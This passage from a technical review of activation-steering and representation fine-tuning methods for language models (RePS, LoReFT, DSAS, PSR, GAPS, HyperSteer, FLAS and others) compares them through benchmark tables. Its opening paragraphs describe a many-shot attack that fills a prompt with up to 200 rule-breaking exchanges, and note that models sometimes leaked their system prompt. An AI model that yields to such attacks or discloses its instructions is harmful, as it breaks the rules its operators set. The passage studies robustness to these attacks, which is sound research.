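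This is the strongest evidence that trained vectors transfer to changed prompts, but the RePS vector's advantage over the system prompt depends on the layer. At layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, the vector scored only 0.518 under attack, less than the system prompt placed before the message. Suppression also varied by rule, working well for emojis, exclamation marks and replies in a particular language, but poorly for the past tense and the passive voice.

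In another attack, the prompt contained up to 200 sample exchanges that broke the rule. As the number of exchanges grew, the RePS vector in Gemma-3-12B resisted the attack much better than a system prompt placed before them, and about as well as one placed after them. When the system prompt came after the exchanges, the model sometimes repeated it to the user.

### Steering only the prompt

All of these vectors act on every token, including those the model writes. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, May 2026) proposed adding the vector to only four tokens, the first two and the last two of the prompt. A transformer stores information about each token it has read and retrieves it through attention when it processes later tokens. The edit therefore still influences the whole answer, even though the vector isn't added to the tokens the model writes.

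Their method, PrOSV, also trains the steering coefficient along with the vector. The usual procedure searches for a good coefficient after training, which takes hundreds of sample answers for each new vector. Training both at once is delicate because only their product αv affects the model, and each update changes the product by

Δ(αv) = Δα · v + α · Δv + Δα · Δv

Bao and colleagues asked how each term grows with n, the number of activations per token. If one term dominates, either the coefficient or the direction hardly learns, and if the sum grows with n, training becomes unstable. They therefore make the coefficient's starting value and learning rate proportional to √n, and those of the direction proportional to 1/√n. In a model with n = 4,096, the coefficient starts at 64 times a tuned constant and the entries of v at around 1/64, so their product is moderate. Developers must still tune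 the constants, but only once per model and layer.

Bao and colleagues trained vectors with a preference loss like that of RePS and compared the prompt-only version with one that steers every token. Besides the AxBench score, the table gives accuracy on grade-school math problems during steering and the steering score on those same problems:

| Model and method | AxBench score | Math accuracy | Steering score on math |
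|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, unsteered | – | 93.0% | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, every token | 0.886 | 4.2% | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B, prompt only | 0.905 | 66.8% | 0.58 |
| Gemma-2-9B, prompting | 1.075 | 88.6% | 1.33 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, unsteered | – | 97.0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B, every token | 0.982 | 6.9% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompt only | 1.102 | 79.2% | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompting | 1.060 | 93.4% | 1.47 |

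The vectors that steer every token score reasonably well on AxBench but leave the models almost unable to solve math problems. AxBench scores don't reflect this because the judge checks whether an answer relates to the instruction, so a fluent answer with faulty arithmetic can pass. Working an unrelated concept into a solution is itself distracting, but prompting Gemma to include the same concept lowered its math score by only about 4 points.

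Steering only the prompt avoids much of the damage. In Gemma, this is partly because the steering is weaker. The math prompts contain about 1,000 tokens, so editing four of them has less influence on the answer. In Qwen, the prompt-only vector steered better than the full one on these long prompts and still preserved far more accuracy.

Steering only the prompt, the gentler method, is easier for users to override. When Bao and colleagues added requests to avoid the concept to the test instructions, steering every token at full strength resisted them best and prompting resisted them least. Steering only the prompt gave a better balance between resistance and accuracy than steering every token at 80% or 50% strength.

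## Representation fine-tuning: a trained edit that depends on the input

BiPO and RePS train a fixed vector, which is added to the activations of every input. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) instead trains a small function that computes the change from the activation itself, so different inputs can receive different changes. *ReFT* (Wu et al., 2024) introduced the approach as an efficient way to adapt a model to a task, not as a fix for unreliable steering vectors. However, the method can move an activation to a chosen position instead of by a chosen distance, which might make the effect of steering more consistent across inputs.

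### How LoReFT edits an activation

The main version, low-rank linear subspace ReFT (LoReFT), replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R is a matrix whose r rows are directions in activation space. The rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so Rh gives the r coordinates of h along these directions. Wh + b computes r new coordinates from the whole activation. The expression in brackets is the difference between the new and old coordinates, and Rᵀ turns that difference into a vector with the same number of dimensions as h.

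Because RRᵀ is the identity matrix, the coordinates after the edit are exactly the new ones:

Rh′ = Rh + (Wh + b − Rh) = Wh + b

The edit doesn't change the part of h at right angles to the r directions. The number r, called the rank, is usually small, such as 4 or 8 in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

The formula comes from an experiment in interpretability research. Researchers test whether a set of directions stores some property by running a model on two inputs and overwriting the first input's coordinates along those directions with the second's. For example, if the directions store whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, this should change the verb the model writes. LoReFT has no second input, so it learns what the new coordinates should be.

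Gradient descent trains R, W and b to make the desired answers more probable, while the model's weights stay frozen. With r = 4, one LoReFT edit in Llama-2-7B has 4 · (4,096 + 4,096 + 1) = 32,772 trained numbers, eight times as many as a steering vector. The ReFT team applied such edits at several layers, but only to the first few and last few tokens of the prompt. Bao and colleagues later borrowed this idea for their prompt-only vectors.

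The ReFT team also tested a simpler version, DiReFT, which drops the right-angle constraint and the subtraction:

h′ = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

### Setting a coordinate instead of shifting it

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the first represents the behavior, with a target value of 2. Input A starts at (0, 1) and input B at (−4, 3). A steering vector of (2, 0) suits A but leaves B well short. LoReFT with R = (1, 0), W = 0 and b = 2 adds 2 to the first number of A and 6 to that of B:

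| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Before steering | (0, 1) | (−4, 3) |
| Fixed vector (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (−2, 3) |
| LoReFT with W = 0, b = 2 | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |

This removes the limitation that Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose saw in CAA, which does not account for how much of the behavior an activation already shows. If inputs respond unevenly only because they start at different points on the steered axis, setting the coordinate should even out the effect.

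The later layers may still respond differently, because their response also depends on the second number. Suppose they respond to the product of the two numbers. The edit moves a third input, C, from (0, −1) to (2, −1), so its product falls from 0 to −2. The edit has the opposite of its intended effect on C, even though it gives C's first number exactly the intended value.

A different W can fix this. With W = (0, 2) and b = 0, the edit sets the first number to twice the second. A moves to (2, 1), B to (6, 3) and C to (−2, −1), and the product rises for all three. No fixed vector along the first axis could raise all three, because A and C need changes in opposite directions. LoReFT could correct anti-steerable inputs as well as inputs that respond weakly, but only if its training examples include inputs like C and the same rule holds for new inputs.

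Training may also find a less helpful W. If W = R, the edit reduces to h + Rᵀb, which only adds the fixed vector Rᵀb to h. The loss depends only on how probable the target answers are, so it does not directly push training toward an even effect.

Changing the strength of the edit also undoes some of the evenness. Wu, Yu and colleagues, who developed RePS, put a steering coefficient α in front of the LoReFT edit. The coordinates after steering are then

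Rh′ = (1 − α) · Rh + α · (Wh + b)

In the example with W = 0, the first numbers of A and B become 1 and −1 at α = 0.5, and 3 and 5 at α = 1.5. They are equal only at α = 1.

### Benchmarks against LoRA

The ReFT team compared their method mainly with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a widely used way to fine-tune a model cheaply. LoRA freezes a weight matrix M and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

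M′ = M + BA

If M has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank of 8 requires training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. After training, developers can merge BA into M, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

The table gives average scores from the ReFT paper. The figures in brackets are the share of parameters each method trained. The instruction-following score is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The language-understanding score averages several kinds of measure, and the other scores are accuracies.

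| Test and model | LoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions, LLaMA-7B | 74.7 (0.83%) | 80.2 (0.031%) |
| Commonsense questions, Llama-3 8B | 80.8 (0.70%) | 86.6 (0.026%) |
| Arithmetic problems, LLaMA-7B | 46.9 (0.83%) | 42.6 (0.031%) |
| Arithmetic problems, LLaMA-13B | 51.1 (0.67%) | 49.6 (0.025%) |
| Instruction following, Llama-2 7B | 81.5 (0.12%) | 85.6 (0.004%) |
| Language understanding, RoBERTa-large | 88.1 (0.23%) | 88.2 (0.014%) |

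LoReFT did better than LoRA on commonsense questions and instruction following with roughly 30 times fewer trained parameters, but worse on arithmetic. The LoRA scores came from earlier papers. DoRA, a refined version of LoRA, reached 85.2 on the Llama-3 commonsense test, which closes most of LoReFT's lead there. All of these models are now old. The scores also measure whether a model learned a task, not whether it shows a behavior evenly across prompts.

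A newer comparison is less favorable to ReFT. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on six tasks covering commonsense, arithmetic and nested lists of operations. ReFT's accuracy was on average 2.8 to 10.9 percentage points below that of full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. LoRA ranged from 2.2 points below to 0.8 above. To make the comparison fair, they applied ReFT at every layer and averaged five runs, but they were also testing a competing method of their own.

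Their method resembles DiReFT and edits the residual stream after every layer. On average, it scored within a point of full fine-tuning while training about as many parameters as ReFT. Editing activations can therefore work about as well as changing weights on these tasks, and ReFT's lower scores probably come from its particular design.

Adila and colleagues also tested fairly directly whether making the edit depend on the input helps. They trained one fixed vector per layer and, separately, a rank-1 edit in the same places, which adds one direction with a strength computed from the activation. The fixed vectors fell 1.7 to 4.7 points short of full fine-tuning, while the input-dependent edits fell 0.9 to 2.8 points short. The input-dependent edit did better in three of the four models and slightly worse in the smaller Llama. Overall, it brought a modest gain, though it also had about twice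 as many trained parameters as the fixed vectors.

### Errors in long reasoning

The ReFT paper suggests that LoReFT struggles with arithmetic because the model has to write out its reasoning before it answers. The edit acts only on the prompt, so its effect weakens as the model writes more.

Liang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning*, found a more serious problem in newer chat models, where training with LoReFT often made math performance worse than no training at all. GSM8K in the table is a set of grade-school problems, and MATH500 is a harder set. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

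| Model and test | Untrained | LoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 87.3 | 87.9 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 59.8 | 43.7 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 96.5 | 96.6 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH500 | 84.2 | 84.4 | 73.0 |

The training data may have caused part of the drop in accuracy, since LoRA lowered Llama's MATH500 score almost as much as LoReFT did. In the other three rows, however, LoRA left accuracy nearly unchanged or slightly improved it, while LoReFT lowered it by 3 to 11 points.

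Liang and colleagues looked for the cause in two experiments. First, they had a ReFT-trained model write the openings of solutions to 100 GSM8K problems and let the original model finish them. The original model did worse with these openings than without them, and longer openings did more harm. Second, they found a direction in the activations that represents the size of a number and pushed activations along it during four-digit additions. Pushes of more than 0.04 caused over five errors per 1,000 sums, and more than 1,000 of ReFT's edits were larger than that along the same direction. Liang and colleagues attributed 18.4% of the errors in their sample to confused or forgotten numbers.

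This analysis focuses on a simpler kind of ReFT, which multiplies each entry of the activation by one trained number and adds a second. That edit continues while the model writes, so small errors can build up. LoReFT edits only the prompt's activations, so it must fail somewhat differently.

As a remedy, Liang and colleagues train the simpler edit only on the first part of each solution, apply it only to the first tokens of the answer and limit its size. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's scores to 91.6% on GSM8K and 63.5% on MATH500. The Qwen3 models, which already solved most of the problems, gained less than one point on these tests.

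### ReFT-r1: one direction to detect and steer

A LoReFT edit has several directions at several layers, so it is hard to say what any of them represents. Wu, Arora and colleagues designed a simpler variant, rank-1 ReFT (ReFT-r1), for AxBench. It trains a single direction w both to detect a concept and to steer toward it.

Each token's detection score is max(0, h · w). During training, the method averages the k highest scores in the text and adds that multiple of w to every token:

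h′ = h + (mean of the k highest scores) · w

If four tokens have scores of 0, 1, 3 and 5 and k is 2, each token receives 4w. The loss is

loss = −log p(answer with the concept) + λ · (sum of the scores outside the top k)

The first term trains w to steer. The second penalizes the leftover score of 1 in the example, so that w responds strongly to a few relevant tokens and hardly at all to the rest.

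At test time, Wu, Arora and colleagues used ReFT-r1 as an ordinary steering vector, adding the same multiple of w to every input. The edit depends on the input only during training, so the gain over a difference-in-means vector must come from a better direction.

These are the average AxBench steering scores, on the scale from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 |
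|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |

LoReFT scored two to five times as high as difference-in-means, and ReFT-r1 scored two to three times as high. ReFT-r1 also detected concepts about as well as difference-in-means, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.938 against 0.942. LoReFT's scores varied less between layers than those of either vector method.

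Each answer scores either 0 or at least 1, so LoReFT's best average of 0.777 means that between 22% and 61% of its answers scored zero. For difference-in-means, at least 68% of answers scored zero.

The comparison with trained vectors is closer. When Wu, Yu and colleagues trained LoReFT and a fixed vector with the same language-modeling loss and varied coefficients, LoReFT scored higher in three of the four settings. The largest gap was 0.790 to 0.568, at layer 20 of the smaller model. At layer 20 of the larger model, the fixed vector scored higher, 0.788 to 0.722. LoReFT had rank 4 and acted on four layers, whereas the vector acted on one, so LoReFT's advantage may come from its greater size as much as from its dependence on the input.

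### The collapse on Gemma 3

On the newer and larger Gemma 3 models, LoReFT lost this advantage:

| Method and loss | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector, language-modeling loss | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| LoRA, language-modeling loss | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| LoReFT, language-modeling loss | 0.714 | 0.129 |
| LoReFT, RePS loss | 0.651 | 0.436 |

An average of 0.129 means that at least 87% of the answers scored zero. The fixed vector, the simplest of the three interventions, worked best in both models.

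Wu, Yu and colleagues caution that a more exhaustive search for training settings might give LoRA and LoReFT better scores, although they had already tried 168 combinations for each pairing of method and loss on these models. LoReFT's low score might therefore improve, but users who want a reliable method would have to run an even longer search.

The length of the answers may have contributed, because an edit to the prompt has less influence on a long answer. Wu, Yu and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens for Gemma 3, compared with 128 for Gemma 2. Bao and colleagues' prompt-only vector did better in Qwen2.5-32B than in their smaller Gemma models, so editing only the prompt does not have to fail in large models. Unstable training is another likely cause, because changing only the loss more than tripled LoReFT's score in the 27-billion-parameter model.

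### Is it fine-tuning under another name?

Some researchers classify ReFT as fine-tuning and others as steering. It trains on examples of desired answers with the usual fine-tuning loss, and Wu, Arora and colleagues list LoReFT among AxBench's fine-tuning baselines, next to LoRA. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, count ReFT as steering, which they regard as a third way to adapt a model, besides changing its weights or its prompt. If ReFT is fine-tuning, one could object that its results are little evidence of whether steering has become more reliable.

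Mathematically, the two are close relatives. Suppose a weight matrix M reads an activation that a linear edit has changed from h to h + Ah. Leaving aside the normalization step in between, the result is

M(h + Ah) = (M + MA)h

which is what the unedited activation would produce if the weights were M + MA. The relation also works in the other direction. A LoRA update of rank 1 adds a fixed vector to a layer's output, multiplied by a number computed from the layer's input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) makes this point about models that generate images and video, and reports that LoRA had no detectable advantage there over fixed steering vectors of the same total size.

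However, a changed weight affects every token, while LoReFT edits only a few tokens of the prompt. Adila and colleagues identify another difference, which arises because a layer adds a computed term F(x) to its input x. Changing the layer's output weights alters only F(x), whereas an edit after the layer acts on the sum x + F(x). For example, suppose F(x) is x for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, so inputs of 3 and −3 give outputs of 6 and −3. Doubling F through the weights changes the outputs to 9 and −3, while multiplying the sum by 1.5 changes them to 9 and −4.5. Training both kinds of change together, constrained to be orthogonal, sometimes gave better results than training either alone.

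In practice, LoReFT has more in common with LoRA than with a difference-in-means vector. LoReFT and LoRA both freeze the original weights during training, and both can be scaled with a coefficient. Developers can switch off either a ReFT edit or an unmerged LoRA edit and get the original model back exactly, so reversibility distinguishes ReFT from full fine-tuning but not from LoRA. Ostermann and colleagues also list avoiding gradient computation as an advantage of steering, but training ReFT requires gradients.

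Ostermann and colleagues rate both difference-based and trained steering as reliable, and their definition of reliability includes stable behavior when the input varies. The rating for difference-based steering is hard to reconcile with the anti-steerable inputs that Tan and colleagues found in every dataset. Ostermann and colleagues based their ratings on published results rather than new tests, and they call the ratings indicative.

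Trained edits are also harder to inspect. A difference-in-means vector can usually detect its concept as well as steer toward it. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) found that the directions learned by DiReFT and LoRA steered well but did only slightly better than random directions on 11 detection tasks. ReFT-r1's direction does detect its concept, but its training explicitly includes the detection score. A developer who inspects an ordinary ReFT edit is therefore unlikely to predict which inputs it will handle badly.

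Training data matters more for ReFT than for a difference-in-means vector because ReFT needs complete sample answers, while the vector can be computed from labelled prompts alone. ReFT doesn't always need many answers. In the original test, LoReFT won 81.9% of comparisons when trained on 1,000 instruction-following examples, compared with 85.6% when trained on the full set, which was 64 times larger. Training on the smaller set took 18 minutes on one graphics processor. Hsu and colleagues gave DiReFT and LoRA only ten answers per task, and a method that takes its direction from labelled prompts and trains only the strength matched or outperformed both.

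How well ReFT transfers to changed prompts is less clear, because most of these tests draw the training and test prompts from similar sources.

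## Trained networks that set the strength or direction for each input

LoReFT computes its whole edit from the activation, but it scored far below a fixed vector on the Gemma 3 models. In some other methods, less of the intervention depends on the input. The simplest keep a fixed vector and train a small gate to set its strength for each input, while others also choose which dimensions of the vector to add. A third group computes the entire intervention from the input and a written description of the behavior.

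### DSAS: scaling the vector by a probability

CAST switches steering on or off once per prompt. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) replaced this switch with a strength between 0 and 1 that can change with every token. For a steering vector v, their method (DSAS) computes

h′ = h + g(h) · α · v, with g(h) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gate g is a logistic classifier that estimates how likely it is that h comes from undesired text. An activation that looks 90% likely to be toxic receives 0.9αv, and one that looks 5% likely receives 0.05αv.

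To reduce toxicity, the team used only 96 sentences. They computed the vector from 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, then trained a gate at each layer to distinguish the same toxic sentences from a control set of 32 other harmless ones. Before training the gates, they compressed the activations to five principal components to avoid fitting noise. Each gate acts on single tokens, but the team had no labels for individual words, so they trained it on each sentence's average activation.

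The table gives the percentage of toxic answers. For each method, it shows the lowest toxicity reached without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3%:

| Model | Unsteered | CAA | CAST | CAA with DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 11.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 11.1 | 9.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 3.5 |

Ordinary text receives little steering, so developers can use a larger α before side effects reach the limit.

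DSAS works only if the classifiers recognize undesired text. If they can't, their estimates stay near 0.5 and DSAS acts like a fixed vector at half strength, which is a milder failure than an on/off switch that stays in the wrong position. The control set is essential when the gate and the intervention are trained together, because without a penalty for changing the control activations, the gates learned strengths close to 1 for every input.

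### Contextual linear activation steering: learning the strength from sample answers

A classifier can detect when steering is appropriate without indicating how much is needed. Contextual linear activation steering, the method of Hsu and colleagues, learns the amount directly:

h′ = h + (c · h + c₀) · d

Here d is a steering vector of length 1. The "sensing vector" c and the constant c₀ turn the activation into a coefficient, which can be negative. If c is zero, the method reduces to a fixed vector with coefficient c₀. Each layer has its own d, c and c₀. Hsu and colleagues extracted d from up to 200 labelled prompts and froze it, then trained c and c₀ with the ordinary language-modeling loss on ten sample answers.

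They compared this with a fixed coefficient and with DSAS on 11 tasks, including step-by-step math, translation and refusing toxic requests. All three methods in the table use the same difference-in-means vectors, so the table isolates the effect of the coefficient. The figures are average accuracies in percent:

| Model | Fixed coefficient | DSAS | Learned coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0 | 67.7 | 82.2 |
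| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.6 | 73.7 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9 | 73.8 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 46.8 | 48.1 | 58.6 |

DSAS did not consistently improve results here, probably in part because every test prompt called for steering, so there was little benefit in detecting which prompts needed it. With vectors from a more elaborate classifier, the learned coefficient raised accuracy by 34 points on math and 35 on avoiding repetition, but by only 1.5 on shifting sentiment, and it lowered accuracy by almost 5 points on writing in an overblown style.

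The learned coefficient can also steer different parts of one answer in opposite directions. Hsu and colleagues asked for a structured record containing a negative rewrite of a text, a positive rewrite and an exact copy. A single vector produced both rewrites and left the copy nearly perfect because its coefficient changed sign within the answer. No fixed coefficient produced both rewrites. But combining behaviors may require training their gates together. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026), the original kind of gate scored 0 in one setting where jointly trained gates scored 74.1.

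The sensing vector appears to do more than adjust the strength of a meaningful direction. In a control experiment, Hsu and colleagues replaced d with a random direction. A fixed coefficient then gave 32.0% accuracy in Qwen, about the same as no steering, but a learned coefficient gave 72.4%. The coefficient is computed from the activation, and adding it to the residual stream along any direction makes it available to later layers. Much of the steering can therefore come from the trained coefficients, which a developer who inspects only d would miss.

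### PSR: imitating a prompt token by token

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) started from the observation that prompting often steers better than vectors do. They had a model answer questions with an instruction, such as "be sycophantic", then ran the same answers through the model without the instruction. The difference between the two sets of activations shows what the instruction changes at each token. It was large at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn sycophantic or not, and close to zero at many other tokens, whereas a fixed vector adds the same amount at every token.

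Their prompt steering replacement (PSR) trains a direction and a gate together:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

If w · h + b is 3 at one token and −2 at the next, the first receives 3αv and the second nothing. PSR is trained on answers the model gave under the instruction, after a judge removed those that were incoherent or didn't show the behavior. PSR processes the question without the instruction, followed by one of these answers. The loss is the mean squared difference between its activations and those the instruction produced, at the steered layer and all later ones. Heyman and Vandeputte also tried the language-modeling loss.

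To isolate the gate, they trained fixed vectors on the same data with the same loss. The table gives a judge's average rating, from 0 to 100, for three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating), with the strength set so that coherence is 80 out of 100:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means, one layer | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
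| PSR, one layer | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| Trained fixed vectors, all layers | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| PSR, all layers | 98.6 | 99.2 | 96.8 |

With one steered layer, the gate adds 10 to 12 points. In the Llama models, training the vector adds more than the gate does. With all layers steered, the gate makes almost no difference. Heyman and Vandeputte found that after constant steering, later layers shift part of the effect to the tokens where a prompt would have acted, partly replacing the gate.

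The gate mattered more for formatting instructions. In Gemma-2-9B, a fixed vector trained with the language-modeling loss at one layer raised compliance only from 11.4% to 13.4%, while PSR reached 66.1%. Both used a coefficient of α = 1, so a larger one might have helped the fixed vector. When all layers were steered, PSR did better in three of four models, but in Mistral-7B the fixed vectors reached 69.2% compliance and PSR reached 61.1%.

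PSR needs a gate that finds the right tokens and a behavior that a single direction can represent. A single direction can't represent some formatting instructions, and for several of them training barely reduced the squared error. PSR also learns one vector per behavior, so it doesn't suit instructions with a variable part, such as the number of sections to write.

### GAPS: choosing which dimensions to steer

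Once a gate opens, the methods above add every component of the vector. *GAPS* applies two further filters to the individual dimensions, which it calls neurons:

h′ = h + α · g(h) · (m · q(h) · v)

The terms inside the brackets are multiplied dimension by dimension. The gate g comes from CAST or DSAS, and m and q contain only zeros and ones. The entries of m are set once, with a 1 for each dimension whose values differ reliably between desired and undesired text. With 700 examples of each, this requires an area under the ROC curve below about 0.39 or above 0.61.

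The filter q changes at every generation step. For each dimension, GAPS fits one bell curve to the values in desired text and another to those in undesired text. It steers the dimension only if the current value is more probable under the undesired curve. Both filters use only means, variances and rankings from the examples used to compute v, so neither needs gradient descent.

Suppose a dimension averages 0 in harmless text and 4 in toxic text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The steering vector's component is then −4. At full strength, a fixed vector moves a toxic value of 4 to 0, but it also moves a harmless 1 to −3. GAPS steers only values above the midpoint of 2, so it leaves the 1 unchanged. It still shifts every value it steers by the same amount, so 2.5 becomes −1.5.

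In Gemma-3 4B, DSAS lowered the share of toxic continuations from 6.5% to 3.5% within a fixed limit on side effects. Adding q, an input-dependent filter, lowered it to 1.3%, and adding both q and a second filter, m, lowered it to 0.5%. In Qwen-3 1.7B, the share was 4.1% with DSAS, 1.9% with q added and 2.3% with both filters added. The filter q outperformed m in seven of eight combinations of model, gate and task, so it accounts for most of the gain.

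GAPS depends on the bell curves fitting each dimension well. It also sets the boundary between them by assuming that desired and undesired text are equally common. If only 1% of the activations came from toxic text, Bayes' rule would move the boundary in the example from 2 to about 3.1, and steering above 2 would change too many harmless values.

### Grft: a gate on a trained edit

Gated representation fine-tuning (Grft) multiplies LoReFT's edit by a gate:

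h′ = h + g(h) · edit(h)

Here edit(h) is the change that LoReFT would make to h, and g is a logistic gate like the one in DSAS.

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Context-Robust LLMs*, developed Grft for models that answer questions using a retrieved passage. Such models tend to repeat whatever the passage claims. Grft trains them to point out when a passage contradicts what they learned in training, and to ignore irrelevant passages. It should make no edit when the passage is sound.

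The training set consists of 400 examples built from 200 questions, half of which the model can answer unaided. Each example has a label z, which is 1 if the edit is needed and 0 if not. The loss adds a term for the gate to the language-modeling loss:

loss = −log p(answer) − [z · log g + (1 − z) · log(1 − g)]

Zeng and colleagues also trained the edit without a gate, and with a gate but without the labels. These are accuracies in percent for Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the longer versions of the contradictory and helpful passages:

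| Method | Contradictory passage | Distracting passage | Passage confirms known answer | Passage supplies unknown answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 25.3 | 44.6 | 99.3 | 97.1 |
| Edit without gate | 45.4 | 67.7 | 94.1 | 88.4 |
| Gate trained without labels | 36.5 | 68.1 | 98.1 | 90.2 |
| Grft | 61.2 | 68.9 | 99.1 | 97.0 |

The edit accounts for most of the gain on bad passages, and the gate prevents nearly all of the damage on good ones. However, the gate lost much of its value without its own labels, which fits the DSAS findings about the control set. Grft's gate also has a harder task than a toxicity detector, because it must detect from a single layer's activations whether the model can answer correctly without the passage and whether the passage agrees with that answer. The baselines did not include a fixed vector, so these results measure what a gate adds to a trained edit.

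### HyperSteer: writing a vector for each prompt

Every method so far needs new examples and new fitting for each behavior. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSteer*, trained one large network that produces vectors on demand. It is a hypernetwork, a network whose output serves as parameters for another one. It reads a description s of the concept, such as "references to Java interfaces", together with the steered model's activations on the prompt x, and produces a vector Δ:

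h′ = h + Δ(s, x)

The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the steered model without its last layers. Sun and colleagues added attention layers that give it access to the steered model's activations. They trained it with the language-modeling loss on about 16,000 AxBench concepts, with 72 sample answers for each. Training changes only the hypernetwork's weights, but for Gemma-2-2B the hypernetwork has almost as many parameters as the steered model.

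A version that reads only the description produces one fixed vector per concept, so comparing it with the full version isolates the effect of the input. The table gives AxBench scores from 0 to 2 at layer 20. The test instructions are new in all columns, and "new concepts" are absent from the training data:

| What the hypernetwork reads | Gemma-2-2B, trained concepts | Gemma-2-2B, new concepts | Gemma-2-9B, trained concepts | Gemma-2-9B, new concepts |
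|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| Description and prompt text | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| Description and activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

Access to the activations raised the scores by 0.23 to 0.34. Sun and colleagues kept the number of parameters roughly equal, so this gain is unlikely to come from extra parameters. On trained concepts, all three versions scored well above difference-in-means vectors.

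The vectors for one concept were similar across prompts, so the input mostly adjusts a common direction. But the hypernetwork must produce the right direction and length for every prompt, and a developer can't inspect the vector in advance because it changes with each prompt.

### FLAS: moving the activation in several steps

HyperSteer computes a single vector and adds it to every token. Flow-based activation steering (FLAS), by Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, moves each token's activation in several small steps and recomputes the direction after each one. A trained network u, the velocity field, takes the current activation, the time t and the concept description c:

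h(k + 1) = h(k) + (T/N) · u(h(k), t(k), c), with t(k) = kT/N

N is the number of steps, normally three, and the total time T controls the strength. If u depended only on the concept, the steps would add up to T · u, an ordinary steering vector with coefficient T.

Suppose each activation is a single number, h, and the velocity is 2 − h. With T = 2 and N = 3, an activation that starts at 0 moves to 1.33, then 1.78, then 1.93. One that starts at −4 moves to 0, then 1.33, then 1.78, and one that starts at 2 stays there. All three end near the same value, whereas a fixed vector would keep them as far apart as they started.

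Jin and colleagues used the same 16,000 concepts as HyperSteer. During training they varied T at random between 0.5 and 2 to keep the strength adjustable. The loss is the language-modeling loss plus 0.1 times the average cosine similarity between the final velocities for different concepts. The second term discourages the network from steering in the same direction for every concept. FLAS trains 98 million parameters for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, far fewer than HyperSteer.

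FLAS scored 1.025 on trained concepts in the smaller Gemma and 1.185 in the larger, with T fixed at 2 for every concept. The difference-in-means vectors scored far lower, even though AxBench chose a separate strength for each. In the larger model, raising the strength of difference-in-means steering soon ruined the fluency of the output, while output steered with FLAS stayed fluent and followed instructions over the whole range tested.

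Jin and colleagues also varied the number of steps and removed parts of the method, testing each change on new concepts in the smaller model. A single step scored 0.837, compared with 1.015 for three, and ten steps brought no clear gain over three. Preventing tokens from exchanging information lowered the score to 0.969, and removing the penalty on similar velocities lowered it to 0.932. These tests show that recomputing the direction helps. None of them used a velocity that ignores the activation, so they isolate the role of the input less cleanly than the HyperSteer comparison does.

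### Unseen concepts

HyperSteer and FLAS need only a description of a concept, so unlike a fixed vector or a DSAS gate, they can be applied to concepts for which nobody has collected examples. When HyperSteer reads the activations, it scores 0.13 to 0.16 points lower on new concepts than on those it was trained on. FLAS scored 1.015 on new concepts in the smaller model, almost as high as on its training concepts, and 1.113 in the larger model, 0.07 lower than on training concepts.

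This ability depends on the size of the training set. HyperSteer's score on new concepts rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training concepts. FLAS improved with each increase in training concepts, from 9 to 16,000, and overtook prompting between 1,900 and 5,500. However, most AxBench concepts are topics, formats or kinds of words, so a good score on unseen concepts is weak evidence that these networks can steer toward an unseen disposition such as sycophancy.

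### Unseen kinds of prompt

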